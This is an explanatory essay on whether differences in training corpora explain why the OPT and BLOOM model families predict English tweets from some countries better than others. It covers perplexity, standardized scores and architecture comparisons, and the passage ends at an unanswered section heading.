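# Do differences in training data explain why language models fit some populations better than others?

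## What does it mean for a model to fit some populations better than others?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. For example, after "so long and thanks for", a good model assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "wasn't" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Chatbots use models of this kind to produce text by picking a probable next word, adding it to what came before, and repeating.

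A language model learns its probabilities from text that people have written, so those probabilities depend on whose text it was trained on. An American, a Nigerian and an Indian can all post in English about the same football match but choose different words and constructions. A model may predict the American's post well and the Indian's badly. Differences in training data are the obvious possible explanation, but testing that explanation is harder than it looks and requires some terminology.

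### How developers build a language model

A model starts as a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic operations whose internal numbers, called parameters, begin at random values. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text, the training corpus, through this network. At each position, the network outputs probabilities for the next word, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually follows more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next word is already in it. Post-training then uses sample instructions and human preferences to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

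Most of a language model's training text usually comes from the web, often from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's snapshots of billions of pages, with Wikipedia and books added. Developers then filter this text. Jurafsky and Martin note that quality filters often favour text that resembles Wikipedia or books, and that toxicity filters wrongly flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English. People from the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of the text that remains.

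The developer also has to choose a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model predicts. Common English words usually stay whole, but words in other languages are split more often. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the German title of a paper by Einstein has 12 words and becomes 27 tokens.

The architecture is the structure of the network. It includes how many layers of computation each token passes through, how wide those layers are, how many attention heads (the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens) each layer has, and how the network represents word order. Hyperparameters are settings the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate (how much each correction changes the parameters), the batch size (how much text goes into each correction) and the number of training tokens. Some papers also count the numbers of layers and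 heads as hyperparameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. Developers often release a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes built with the same recipe and corpus.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the score that pretraining drives down. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model predicted with certainty costs nothing, and the cost rises as the probability falls. Perplexity takes the average loss over a text and undoes the logarithm:

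perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] )

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to one token given all the tokens before it. Suppose a sentence starts with "She" and the model has three tokens left to predict. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| knows | 1/8 | 2.079 |
| the | 1/2 | 0.693 |
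| answer | 1/4 | 1.386 |

The losses add up to 4.159 and average 1.386. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, illustrates this with a toy language of three words: red, blue and green. The test text is "red red red red blue". A model trained on equal amounts of each colour gives every word a probability of 1/3, and its perplexity is 3. A model trained mostly on red gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, and its perplexity is 1.89. If red and blue are swapped, so that the text reads "blue blue blue blue red", the first model's perplexity is still 3, but the second's rises to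 6.60. The two texts are equally regular, but the second model's perplexity is more than three times as high on the mostly blue text because its training data was mostly red.

The chapter concludes that developers need training text in the right dialect or variety, especially for social media, where a post may contain a word like "finna", which marks the immediate future in African American English and does not occur in other varieties.

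Comparing perplexities across models is less straightforward, because perplexity depends on n, the number of tokens, which varies with the tokenizer. Suppose two models assign a sentence the same total probability, 1/4096. If one tokenizer splits the sentence into four tokens, the first model's perplexity is 8. If the other splits it into six, the second model's perplexity is 4, which looks twice as good even though both models predicted the sentence equally well. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend perplexity mainly for comparing models that share a tokenizer. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, also prefer a fixed vocabulary, and consider counting bytes instead of tokens only a partial remedy.

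### Standardized perplexity and population skew

Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, had to compare two model families, OPT and BLOOM, on English tweets from around the world. They dropped absolute scores and asked where each sample of tweets stood relative to a model's own average:

standardized perplexity = (perplexity of the sample − the model's mean perplexity) / the model's standard deviation

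The standard deviation measures how widely the model's perplexities spread around their mean. A sample with a perplexity of 40 scores +2 on a model with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, as does a sample with a perplexity of 80 on a model with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Both perplexities are unusually high for their models, and a positive score always means a worse fit than the model's average.

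Standardizing removes both the overall level and the spread of a model's perplexities. A model whose perplexities run from 29 to 31 across the world can have the same standardized scores as one whose perplexities run from 10 to 50, although the second fits populations far more unequally. If two models have the same standardized perplexities, the same places are harder for both and the relative distances between places are the same, but the absolute gaps may differ greatly in size.

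A population skew is a consistent difference in how well a model predicts text from different geographic populations writing in the same language and register. Dunn and colleagues reason that an adequate general model of English would work equally well for everyone who writes English in a given register. To the extent that a model works better for one population, it is a model of that population's English.

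Both conditions in the definition matter. Without the first, the skew could just reflect a model being better at English than Thai. The second matters because register, meaning the kind of writing (a tweet, a contract, a recipe), affects perplexity on its own. Magnusson and colleagues found higher perplexity on short posts from the social network Gab than on long threads from the message board 4chan, and attributed the difference largely to how much preceding text the model had. If Indian samples were all short posts and American samples all long threads, the resulting gap would mostly reflect the length of the text rather than the country it came from.

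A genuine difference in fit might arise from a feature of Indian English. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists several such features, including the "-ing" form of verbs such as "know" and "understand", which standard American English rarely uses that way. An Indian writer may put "She is knowing the answer" where an American writes "She knows the answer". Suppose the model from the earlier example gives "is" a probability of 1/4, "knowing" 1/512, "the" 1/2 and "answer" 1/4. The perplexity of the Indian sentence is then 11.3, against 4 for the American one, mostly because of the low probability of "knowing". If the corpus had contained more sentences of this kind, the model might have given "knowing" 1/16, and the perplexity would have been 4.8.

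A skew appears when such differences add up over many samples from a place. Many differences could contribute. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) works with 22 features of Indian English, many of which other dialects share. Vocabulary adds more, such as "kitty party", a social lunch at which the guests pay into a pool and draw lots for the money. Place names and local celebrities also differ, though they have nothing to do with grammar. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity cannot separate a model's knowledge of a population's language from its knowledge of that population's world.

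### What a matched comparison can show

The most direct way to test whether a corpus causes a skew is controlled pretraining, in which researchers train new models from scratch and change only the corpus between runs. That is a lot of work, so they often settle for a matched comparison, in which they look for two existing models that differ only in the factor of interest.

A pretrained model's behavior depends on its corpus, tokenizer, architecture and hyperparameters, the order of its training text, and the random initial values of its parameters. If two models share all of these except the corpus and still behave differently, the difference must come from the corpus. Dunn and colleagues rely on this argument when they write that, with largely equivalent architectures, they expect any differences between their models to result from the training corpora.

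The argument depends on the models differing only in their corpus. If their tokenizers also differ, either the corpus or the tokenizer could explain a difference in behaviour. Magnusson and colleagues' guidelines for fair comparison give an idea of how much else must be controlled. They cover the vocabulary, the order of the training text, overlap between training and test material, and how the software splits long documents.

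If the two models behave alike, the differences between their corpora had little effect on the behaviour in question, unless some other difference cancelled that effect. What the corpora have in common may still have affected it.

### Two claims about the training data

"The training data explain the skew" can mean either of two things:

- (a) Differences between corpora explain differences in skew between models.
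- (b) The geographic make-up of corpora, meaning how much of their text comes from each population, explains the skew that all the models share.

For example, suppose one model has a standardized perplexity of +1.2 for some country and another has +0.8. The shared part is their average, +1.0, and each model departs from it by 0.2. Claim (a) is about the departures, while claim (b) is about the shared part. A comparison between the two models, however well matched, measures only the departures.

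Suppose one ship's crew lives on salt beef and biscuit and another's on salt pork and biscuit, and after some months at sea both have scurvy. Comparing the crews shows that the choice between beef and pork does not matter. It cannot show whether food matters, because both diets lacked the fresh fruit and vegetables that would have supplied enough vitamin C to prevent scurvy. A third ship with a hold full of lemons would have settled the matter. From the first two ships alone, a doctor who concluded that scurvy has nothing to do with food would be wrong, and one who blamed the food would be right only by luck, since both crews also breathed the same sea air and slept in the same damp, and the comparison does not rule those out.

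*Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics* cites the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's argument that the causes of differences in disease within a population are usually distinct from the causes of differences between populations. If everyone in a town smokes equally, smoking can explain why the town has so much lung cancer, but not why one resident has it and a neighbour does not.

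Two training corpora can differ in their sources, filters and mix of languages and still under-represent the same populations, for example by containing the same small share of English from India. If claim (b) is true, two models trained on such corpora should show nearly the same skew. A shared skew would match that prediction and leave little for claim (a) to explain.

It would not prove claim (b). The models also share an architecture and are tested on the same texts, some of which may have a higher intrinsic difficulty, meaning that even a perfect model of the people who wrote them would predict them less well. Conversely, extra Indian newspapers in one corpus might lower that model's score for India a little, which would support claim (a), even if most of the gap came from something other than the corpus.

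A shared skew would count against claim (b) if the two corpora drew on populations in clearly different proportions and the skew was still the same. That argument requires knowing the proportions, which Dunn and colleagues did not know for either family.

If two model families trained on different corpora are skewed toward the same populations, how much can we infer about whether the skew came from the training data? And does the skew change when developers change only the corpus?

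## What did the comparison of OPT and BLOOM find?

Dunn and colleagues presented their comparison of two model families, OPT and BLOOM, in May 2024 at LREC-COLING, a computational linguistics conference in Turin. Facebook built OPT and trained it on English alone. BigScience, an international research collaboration, built BLOOM and trained it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

Dunn and colleagues tested three sizes from each family. The BLOOM models have 560 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The paper's text gives inconsistent sizes for the OPT models, but the conference slides list them as 350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion. All six models are small, and the study did not include the full BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters.

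### How the test worked

To get comparable English from many places, Dunn and colleagues used geo-referenced tweets, which record where they were posted, from within 25 km of an airport. Each airport stands for the metropolitan area around it. They used two language-identification programs to pick out the English tweets. They had tweets from about 15,000 cities, but only 927 places had enough English to use. (One table in the paper counts 974 places, and the text uses both numbers.)

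People in different places also tweet about different things, and tweets about cricket may be harder for a model to predict than tweets about baseball, whoever writes them. To limit this problem, the researchers chose 250 common keywords, such as "know", "money", "family" and "covid". They avoided purely grammatical words like "the" and words tied to one topic, like "Biden". They then built sub-corpora, each with one tweet for every keyword. The 86,186 sub-corpora come from 130 countries and average about 3,910 words each, for a total of about 21.5 million tweets and 337 million words.

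Because every sub-corpus has the same mix of keywords, a model with no population skew should have about the same perplexity on each. But the keywords don't fully determine the topic. A tweet containing "state" might be about a college football team in Ohio or the government of Kerala.

The sampling is also uneven. Oceania has 10,430 sub-corpora from 36 places, or about 290 per place, while South America has 1,237 from 92 places, or about 13 per place. Brazil, which the paper counts separately, has 57. This affects the standardized scores because zero is the mean over all the sub-corpora, and Western Europe, with 20,100, affects that mean far more than South America does.

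### Which populations do the models fit best?

OPT and BLOOM both fit North America and Britain best and South and Southeast Asia worst. Dunn and colleagues mapped the 100 cities with the lowest average perplexity and the 100 with the highest, leaving out cities with fewer than 10 sub-corpora. Most of the best-fitting cities are in North America, and the very best include several in the middle and southwest of the United States. Most of the worst-fitting cities are in India and Southeast Asia. The maps for the two model families are similar, except that OPT's worst 100 also include some cities in Europe.

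On the map for BLOOM 3B, Mexico is, surprisingly, in the best-fitting group with the United States, and Argentina, Spain and Mongolia all fit better than Australia. Few Mongolians speak English at home, so this probably doesn't mean that the model fits Mongolian English especially well. The people who tweet in English near a Mongolian airport may be visitors, foreign residents or unusually well-educated locals. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) points out that geo-referenced tweets carry no explicit information about the writer's social background, so they can't settle this.

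The paper gives average scores for 22 countries for the largest model in each family. The table below lists the countries from best fit to worst, based on the average of their two scores. The last column is the BLOOM score minus the OPT score.

| Country | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 | +0.16 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 | −0.05 |
| Canada | −0.79 | −0.86 | −0.07 |
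| Ireland | −0.61 | −0.73 | −0.12 |
| New Zealand | −0.20 | −0.46 | −0.26 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.11 |
| China | −0.04 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Russia | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| South Africa | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Tanzania | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.08 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 | −0.16 |
| South Korea | 0.16 | 0.19 | +0.03 |
| Netherlands | 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| Nepal | 0.15 | 0.27 | +0.12 |
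| Japan | 0.20 | 0.54 | +0.34 |
| France | 0.61 | 0.15 | −0.46 |
| Kenya | 0.21 | 0.56 | +0.35 |
| Bangladesh | 0.39 | 0.45 | +0.06 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 | +0.79 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 | +0.07 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 | +0.51 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 | −0.22 |

The gap in fit between the United States and India is 2.23 standard deviations for OPT and 2.14 for BLOOM. In both models, Australia's fit is closer to Nigeria's than to that of the United States, so having English as the majority language doesn't guarantee a good fit.

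Average scores also vary widely between places within some countries. The researchers measured the standard deviation of these scores, which is 0.19 across 26 places in the United Kingdom and 0.22 across 15 in Australia, but 1.29 across 54 places in India and 1.96 across 25 in Indonesia. If the scores of Indian places followed a bell curve, roughly one in five places would fit better than the world average. Rich English-speaking countries are usually more uniform, though Ireland has a standard deviation of 1.16.

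Dunn and colleagues plotted the full range of OPT 2.7B's scores in five American and five Indian cities. The model fit the American cities better, and the samples within each American city were more alike. Raleigh, North Carolina, had somewhat higher perplexity than the other American cities, but the difference was small compared with the gap between the two countries.

### How much of the skew do the two families share?

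The usual measure of agreement between two sets of scores is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For the country table, x is a country's OPT score and y is its BLOOM score. Their averages over the 22 countries, x̄ and ȳ, are both about 0.11. The United States adds (−1.17 − 0.11) × (−1.01 − 0.11), or 1.43, to the sum in the numerator of r, and India adds 0.97. These contributions are large because each country's two scores are far from the average and on the same side of it. Pakistan adds almost nothing because its OPT score is at the average. The Netherlands subtracts 0.06 because its OPT score is above the average and its BLOOM score is below. The whole sum is 7.97, so r is 7.97 / √(7.90 × 9.95), or 0.90.

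The square of r is 0.81, so a straight-line prediction from one model's scores would account for about four-fifths of the variance between countries in the other model's scores.

Dunn and colleagues calculated correlations between all six models. Different sizes of OPT correlate at 0.93 to 0.99. Models from different families correlate in the upper 0.80s, except for the smallest BLOOM model, which correlates less strongly with every other model. The OPT models share a developer and a corpus, so their correlations give a baseline for how much such models can disagree. Based on the squared correlations, 2% to 14% of the variance is unshared between OPT models, compared with a fifth to a quarter between families, again excluding the smallest BLOOM model. So some of the disagreement between OPT and BLOOM is of a kind that also arises when the corpus is the same.

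BLOOM 560M is a more serious complication. It has the same training corpus as BLOOM 3B, yet the paper describes it as "quite different from the other BLOOM models". BLOOM 3B is closer to OPT 2.7B, which has a different corpus, than to BLOOM 560M. Something other than the corpus can therefore change a model's skew by at least as much as switching families does. The paper concludes that size makes no difference, but this holds for only five of its six models.

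The high correlation also comes mostly from the countries at the two ends of the table. Both models fit the six countries with an English-speaking majority well, and both fit India, Malaysia and the Philippines badly. Without those nine countries, the correlation among the other 13 is only 0.09. Removing the extremes usually lowers a correlation, and 13 countries are too few for a precise estimate, so this doesn't prove that the two rankings differ in the middle of the table, but there is little sign that they are similar there. A common explanation therefore needs to cover only why both models fit a few rich English-speaking countries unusually well and a few countries in South and Southeast Asia unusually badly, rather than a shared ranking of the whole world.

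### Where do OPT and BLOOM disagree?

OPT and BLOOM differ most on Pakistan. OPT fits it about as well as it fits Russia, while BLOOM fits it almost as badly as it fits India. The next largest differences are for the Philippines, which BLOOM fits worse than OPT does, and the Netherlands and France, which BLOOM fits better. These four countries account for 70% of the squared differences in the table, and Pakistan alone accounts for about a third. Without Pakistan, the overall correlation would be 0.93.

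Both models scored the same tweets, so they must have responded to them differently. An unusual batch of tweets from Lahore can't explain the disagreement by itself. In the terms of the previous section, the shared part of Pakistan's score is about 0.51, and each model departs from it by about 0.40. For India, the shared part is 1.10 and the departure is 0.04, about a tenth of Pakistan's. Differences between the training corpora could explain these departures.

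The disagreements between OPT and BLOOM are good places to look for an effect of the training corpus, but they don't show that there is one. BLOOM was trained on many languages and OPT only on English, so BLOOM may do better on English tweets from France because its corpus included French names and phrases. By the same reasoning, though, BLOOM should do at least as well as OPT in other multilingual countries, and it does worse in Pakistan, the Philippines and Kenya. Each of these could have its own explanation, such as a shortage of Pakistani news sites in BLOOM's corpus, but with two models and 22 countries it's easy to find an explanation for any pattern. The families also differ in their tokenizers, and the results for BLOOM 560M show that even models from the same family can disagree.

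### Would different tweets have given the same result?

The scores might depend on what people were tweeting about when the researchers collected the data. To check this, Dunn and colleagues took the 153 places with more than 150 sub-corpora each and divided each place's samples into an earlier and a later group. They then used a t-test to estimate whether the two groups' average scores differed by more than chance would easily produce.

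Five of the 153 places showed a significant difference for OPT 2.7B: Hong Kong, Karachi, Lahore, Düsseldorf and South London. Four places showed one for BLOOM 3B: Kabul, Lahore, Düsseldorf and Tbilisi. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight places would show a difference by chance even if the scores were perfectly stable, so both counts are slightly lower than expected. The paper's figure of 97.4% consistent places is for BLOOM, and the figure for OPT is 96.7%.

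This is good evidence that the skew is not an accident of timing, at least where there is plenty of data. The test could not cover thinly sampled places, including all of Brazil and Russia, which each have fewer than 150 sub-corpora. It also can't show why a place has a high score. Manila's scores would be equally stable whether the training corpora contained too little Filipino text or people there consistently wrote tweets that are hard for any model to predict.

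### Can wealth, population or history predict the skew?

The researchers then looked for features of a place that would predict how well the models fit it. They began with population, since a country with more people might produce more training text, but found no clear relationship. Perplexity rose slightly with population, though it should have fallen if more people meant better representation. They attributed the rise to China and India, which they describe as having poor fits. That description is more accurate for India than for China, which is close to the world average in their country table.

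Income per head did no better as an explanation, and a single outlier produced what little trend there was. The researchers had tested it because richer countries have better internet access and might contribute more to the web. Finally, they used international air travel to measure how well connected each place is, with estimates for individual airports from a model of the 2010 flight network. This test included all the local places instead of national averages, and again they found no real relationship.

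These three are weak tests of whether the geographic make-up of the corpora explains the skew, because none of them measures how much English text a place contributed. Japan is rich and populous, but its people mostly write in Japanese. India has a huge population, but many Indians write little or no English online. A link between the amount of training text and the quality of the fit could exist without showing up in any of these plots.

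The history of English in each country explains the results better. The linguist Braj Kachru divided the English-speaking world into three circles. In the inner circle, which includes the United States, Britain and Australia, settlers brought English, and it is now the majority language. In the outer circle, which includes India, Nigeria and Kenya, English arrived through colonial rule. *Wiktionary as a Crowdsourced Lexicon for English Dialects* (2026) describes the outer-circle countries as former British colonies, though its own list includes the Philippines, which the United States ruled. In the expanding circle, which includes China, France and Japan, people learn English as a foreign language for business and other international uses. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) had already tested models on a collection of 12 national and regional Englishes, partly because they represented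 Kachru's circles.

In the study's country table, the inner circle averages −0.64 for OPT and −0.72 for BLOOM, the outer circle 0.56 and 0.74, and the expanding circle 0.23 and 0.11. On average, both models fit people in the expanding circle, who learned English as a foreign language, better than people in the outer circle, where English has been an official or everyday language for generations. One possible reason is that Dutch or Korean learners aim at British or American English, while Indians and Filipinos have established varieties of their own.

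Dunn and colleagues conclude that history can't fully explain the skew. Their main example is the Netherlands, which they say both models fit better than many outer-circle countries. BLOOM does fit the Netherlands better than all eight outer-circle countries in the table, but OPT fits it worse than five of them.

The circles explain more than the paper's summary suggests. Sorting 21 of the countries into the three circles accounts for 64% of the variance in OPT's scores and 73% in BLOOM's, compared with an average of about 10% for random groups of the same sizes. This excludes South Africa, which the paper places between circles. The paper is right that the circles leave much of the variation unexplained. Nigeria and Malaysia are both in the outer circle, but their OPT scores are 0.22 and 1.38. The 21 countries are also only about a sixth of the 130 in the study, so the figures might not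 hold for the rest. Even so, the paper goes too far in calling the skew "unpredictable" and its variations "arbitrary".

### Have later studies found the same pattern?

No one seems to have run the same test on newer models. Dunn's later work includes a 2026 paper on bias against less prestigious dialects of Arabic, which the University of Illinois' *Jonathan Dunn* page lists. Other researchers have studied the question in different ways.

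Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) made the closest check in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*. They used a program to rewrite exam and search questions from standard American English into the grammar of other varieties, for example changing "She is always studying" to "She always be studying". This keeps the subject matter the same, which isn't possible when comparing tweets from different countries. They measured perplexity with a model trained on FineWeb, a public web corpus. On science questions, average perplexity was about 47 in standard American English, 94 with Chicano English rules, 241 with African American English rules, 493 with Indian English rules and 1,196 with Singaporean English rules.

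The results are again worst for the Asian varieties, this time with a different corpus and without any local place names or celebrities. But a program produced the Singaporean versions of the questions, not Singaporeans. It gives extra weight to rare constructions and rewrites the questions much more heavily for some varieties than for others. The Singaporean rules changed 11,642 of the science questions, and the Chicano rules only 4,325. Any model trained on ordinary text would probably predict heavily rewritten questions poorly, so the size of the increases is weak evidence of how well a model would predict real Singaporean writing.

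Newer model families also share a dialect gap within the United States. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on pairs of questions, with one version in standard American English and the other in African American English. In 93% of the pairs, the models' next-token predictions were on average less certain for the African American English version. As with OPT and BLOOM, models from different developers, trained on different corpora, had a gap in the same direction.

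Results from tests of geographic knowledge are more mixed. *Evaluation of Geographical Distortions in Language Models* applied several other measures to ten models and found that they consistently over-represented Western countries. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested whether models could reason about times and places, and found that they did no better on Western, richer or more densely populated countries. Apparently, a model can work out the time in a city such as Jakarta even if it is not good at predicting what people there will tweet.

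### Do the authors contradict themselves about the cause?

After comparing the six models, Dunn and colleagues write that model size and the specific training data "do not change the overall skew". In their conclusion, they name "the geographic distribution of the training corpora" as a potential cause. These statements can seem contradictory, because the first appears to rule out the training data as an explanation.

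The two statements are consistent. The first is about the differences between the two corpora, while the second leaves room for something they share, such as a lot of American text and very little Filipino text. Other work suggests that a corpus can have this kind of effect. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, found that models trained on English news from one continent predicted that continent's news best. This doesn't show that the same thing happened with OPT and BLOOM, and the paper comparing them states that "we do not yet know why" the models fit some populations better.

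Dunn and colleagues are less cautious in their conference slides, where they conclude that "geographic skew in training corpora persists downstream in trained models". Their evidence that web text is geographically uneven comes from Dunn's earlier work mapping the languages of the web, and their evidence that the models fit some places better than others comes from the new perplexity scores. To connect the two, they would still need to measure how much text from each place went into OPT's and BLOOM's own corpora and check whether the places with little text are the ones with high perplexity.

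The paper's scores can't fill that gap, although the paper suggests using them to estimate where the training data came from. The estimate assumes that models fit a population better when the corpus contains more text from that population. If Filipino tweets have high perplexity for some other reason, the method will indicate a shortage of Filipino training text even if there was none.

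## Does matching the architecture isolate the effect of the training data?

Dunn and colleagues' argument depends on OPT and BLOOM having nearly the same architecture. As evidence, the researchers give the numbers of layers and attention heads and the widths of the networks. The developers' papers list many more settings, and the two families match on only some of them.

### How closely do OPT and BLOOM match?

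The models are similar by design. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) took most of its settings from OpenAI's GPT-3, and *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) based the shapes of its smaller networks on GPT-3 and OPT. This table covers the settings that change with model size.

| Setting | OPT 350M | BLOOM 560M | OPT 1.3B | BLOOM 1.7B | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
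| All parameters | 350M | 559M | 1.3B | 1.7B | 2.7B | 3.0B | No |
| Parameters outside the vocabulary | 302M | 302M | 1.21B | 1.21B | 2.52B | 2.36B | Nearly |
| Layers | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 32 | 30 | Nearly |
| Attention heads | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 32 | 32 | Not in the middle pair |
| Width | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 2,560 | Yes |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 | Yes |
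| Tokens per batch | 0.5M | 0.5M | 1M | 1M | 1M | 1M | Yes |

The second row is an estimate, and it shows that the models match more closely than their names suggest. A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and in BLOOM each list is as long as the network is wide. In BLOOM 560M, these lists contain 250,680 × 1,024, or 257 million, parameters, which is 46% of the model. The rest of a network of this kind has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, or 302 million for both of the smallest models. BLOOM 560M is bigger than OPT 350M almost entirely because it has a bigger vocabulary.

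Dunn and colleagues write that the smaller models have 16 attention heads and the larger ones 32, but OPT 1.3B has twice as many as BLOOM 1.7B, so the architectures match less closely than they thought. There is no obvious reason why this difference would favour one country's English over another's.

The next table covers settings that are the same, or nearly the same, throughout a family.

| Setting | OPT | BLOOM | Match |
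|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Learned | ALiBi | No |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU | No |
| Layer normalization | Before attention (after it in OPT 350M) | Before attention, plus an extra one at the start | No |
| Vocabulary | 50,272 tokens | 250,680 tokens | No |
| Dropout | 0.1 | None | No |
| Training tokens | About 300 billion | 341 billion | Nearly |
| Learning-rate decay | Straight line | Cosine curve | Nearly |

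Position encoding gives the network each token's position in the text. OPT learns a set of numbers for each position, while BLOOM's method, ALiBi, gives tokens less weight the further back they are. The activation function is a small calculation applied throughout the network. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and GELU does something similar more smoothly. Layer normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep training stable, and dropout randomly sets some of them to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one.

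The learning-rate schedules differ less than they appear to. OPT's rate falls to 10% of its peak. BigScience planned to decay the rate over 410 billion tokens but stopped training the smaller models at 341 billion, when the rate had fallen along a cosine curve to between 10% and 13% of its peak. The two families also share several settings that neither table lists, including the training sequence length (2,048 tokens) and the main settings of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters.

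Comparing token counts understates the difference between OPT's and BLOOM's training. OPT's corpus has only about 180 billion tokens, so OPT was trained on the average passage about 1.7 times. BLOOM was trained on its text roughly once, and less than a third of that text was English.

So the networks match well in size, shape and pace of training, but poorly in most of their internal components and in vocabulary.

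### Are the smallest models unusual?

OPT 350M has an unusual architecture for an OPT model. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) and Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json*, the settings file on the site that hosts the model, both show that the published model normalizes after the attention step. Hugging Face's documentation lists normalizing before attention as the default for OPT models. The settings file also shows that OPT 350M stores each token as 512 numbers and then expands them to the network's width of 1,024. The documentation uses OPT 350M as its example of a model with narrower token representations.

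According to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), networks that normalize after each sublayer rather than before it are harder to train but usually perform better if training succeeds. They are harder to train because the corrections to the weights near the output start out very large.

OPT 350M does not have an unusual skew, despite its unusual placement of the normalization. The outlier is BLOOM 560M, which has the same basic design as the larger BLOOM models. This is mild evidence that the placement of the normalization has little effect on which populations a model fits.

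BLOOM 560M may be too small for its corpus. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, trained multilingual models of several sizes while planning BLOOM. In models with fewer than a billion parameters, the loss for Malayalam, Odia and Telugu rose towards the end of training. The researchers concluded that these models lacked the capacity for so many languages, and that learning the common ones made them forget the rare ones. Such a model might also get worse at less common kinds of English, but nobody seems to have tested this. BLOOM 560M could also be the result of an unlucky training run.

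### How much do the unmatched settings matter?

Le Scao and colleagues also changed one setting at a time in models with 1.3 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on 27 English tasks, where random guessing would score 33.3%. Their training corpora were OSCAR and C4, both filtered versions of Common Crawl, and the Pile, which adds academic papers, computer code and other sources to web text.

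| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned positions to ALiBi | 41.71 | 43.70 | +1.99 |
| GELU to SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 42.79 | 42.95 | +0.16 |
| Adding normalization at the start | 43.46 | 42.24 | −1.22 |
| The Pile to C4 | 42.79 | 42.77 | −0.02 |
| The Pile to OSCAR | 42.79 | 41.72 | −1.07 |
| English OSCAR to multilingual OSCAR | 41.72 | 38.55 | −3.17 |

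Changing the position encoding, which differs between OPT and BLOOM, made almost twice as much difference as replacing the Pile with OSCAR. This suggests that two architectures can have the same number of layers and the same width without being equivalent. But training on many languages instead of English alone had the largest effect, and this is the most obvious difference between the two families' corpora. The experiments didn't include ReLU, so they can't show whether OPT's activation function matters.

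BLOOM's two main departures from the standard design also have opposite effects. ALiBi adds 1.99 points and the extra normalization takes away 1.22. If the two effects add up, the net gain is only 0.77 points, and someone who compared only the finished models might think that neither choice had much effect.

These figures measure general ability, though, and an architectural choice affects the skew only if it helps with some populations more than others. If ALiBi made American and Indian tweets more predictable by the same amount, the standardized scores would stay the same. None of these experiments tested for uneven effects. The tokenizer seems more likely to affect the skew than the position encoding, because its vocabulary comes from a particular body of text and may suit some populations' words better than others'.

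### What can one pair of families show?

For any one place, the difference between OPT's score and BLOOM's is the sum of several effects:

difference = corpus + tokenizer + architecture + training settings + chance

This is a simplification, because the effects may also depend on one another. The comparison measures only their combined effect. Pakistan's scores from the largest model in each family illustrate the problem.

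| | OPT's corpus | BLOOM's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| OPT's architecture and tokenizer | 0.11 | No such model |
| BLOOM's architecture and tokenizer | No such model | 0.90 |

A model with OPT's architecture trained on BLOOM's corpus would score about 0.90 if the corpus is responsible for the gap, and about 0.11 if the architecture or tokenizer is. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because every unmatched setting changes together with the corpus.

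BigScience's researchers had the same problem with their own models. Their best 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 43.46 on the 27 tasks, against 45.30 for an OpenAI model that they assumed was the same size. They thought different training data most likely explained the gap, but they couldn't check because OpenAI had not released its data.

Two models can also have similar scores because the effects in the sum cancel. India's two scores are nearly equal, which might mean that the corpora had no effect, or that BLOOM's corpus made its fit worse by half a standard deviation and its tokenizer made up for it. Cancellation is a reasonable worry for one country, but it is much less plausible for the whole pattern, since the tokenizer and architecture would have to offset the corpus by the right amount in the United States, Britain, India, Malaysia and the Philippines. So even with an imperfect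 match, the comparison is decent evidence that differences between the two corpora did not produce the main skew, though it is poor evidence about the cause of any particular disagreement, such as the one over Pakistan.

### Do three sizes count as three tests?

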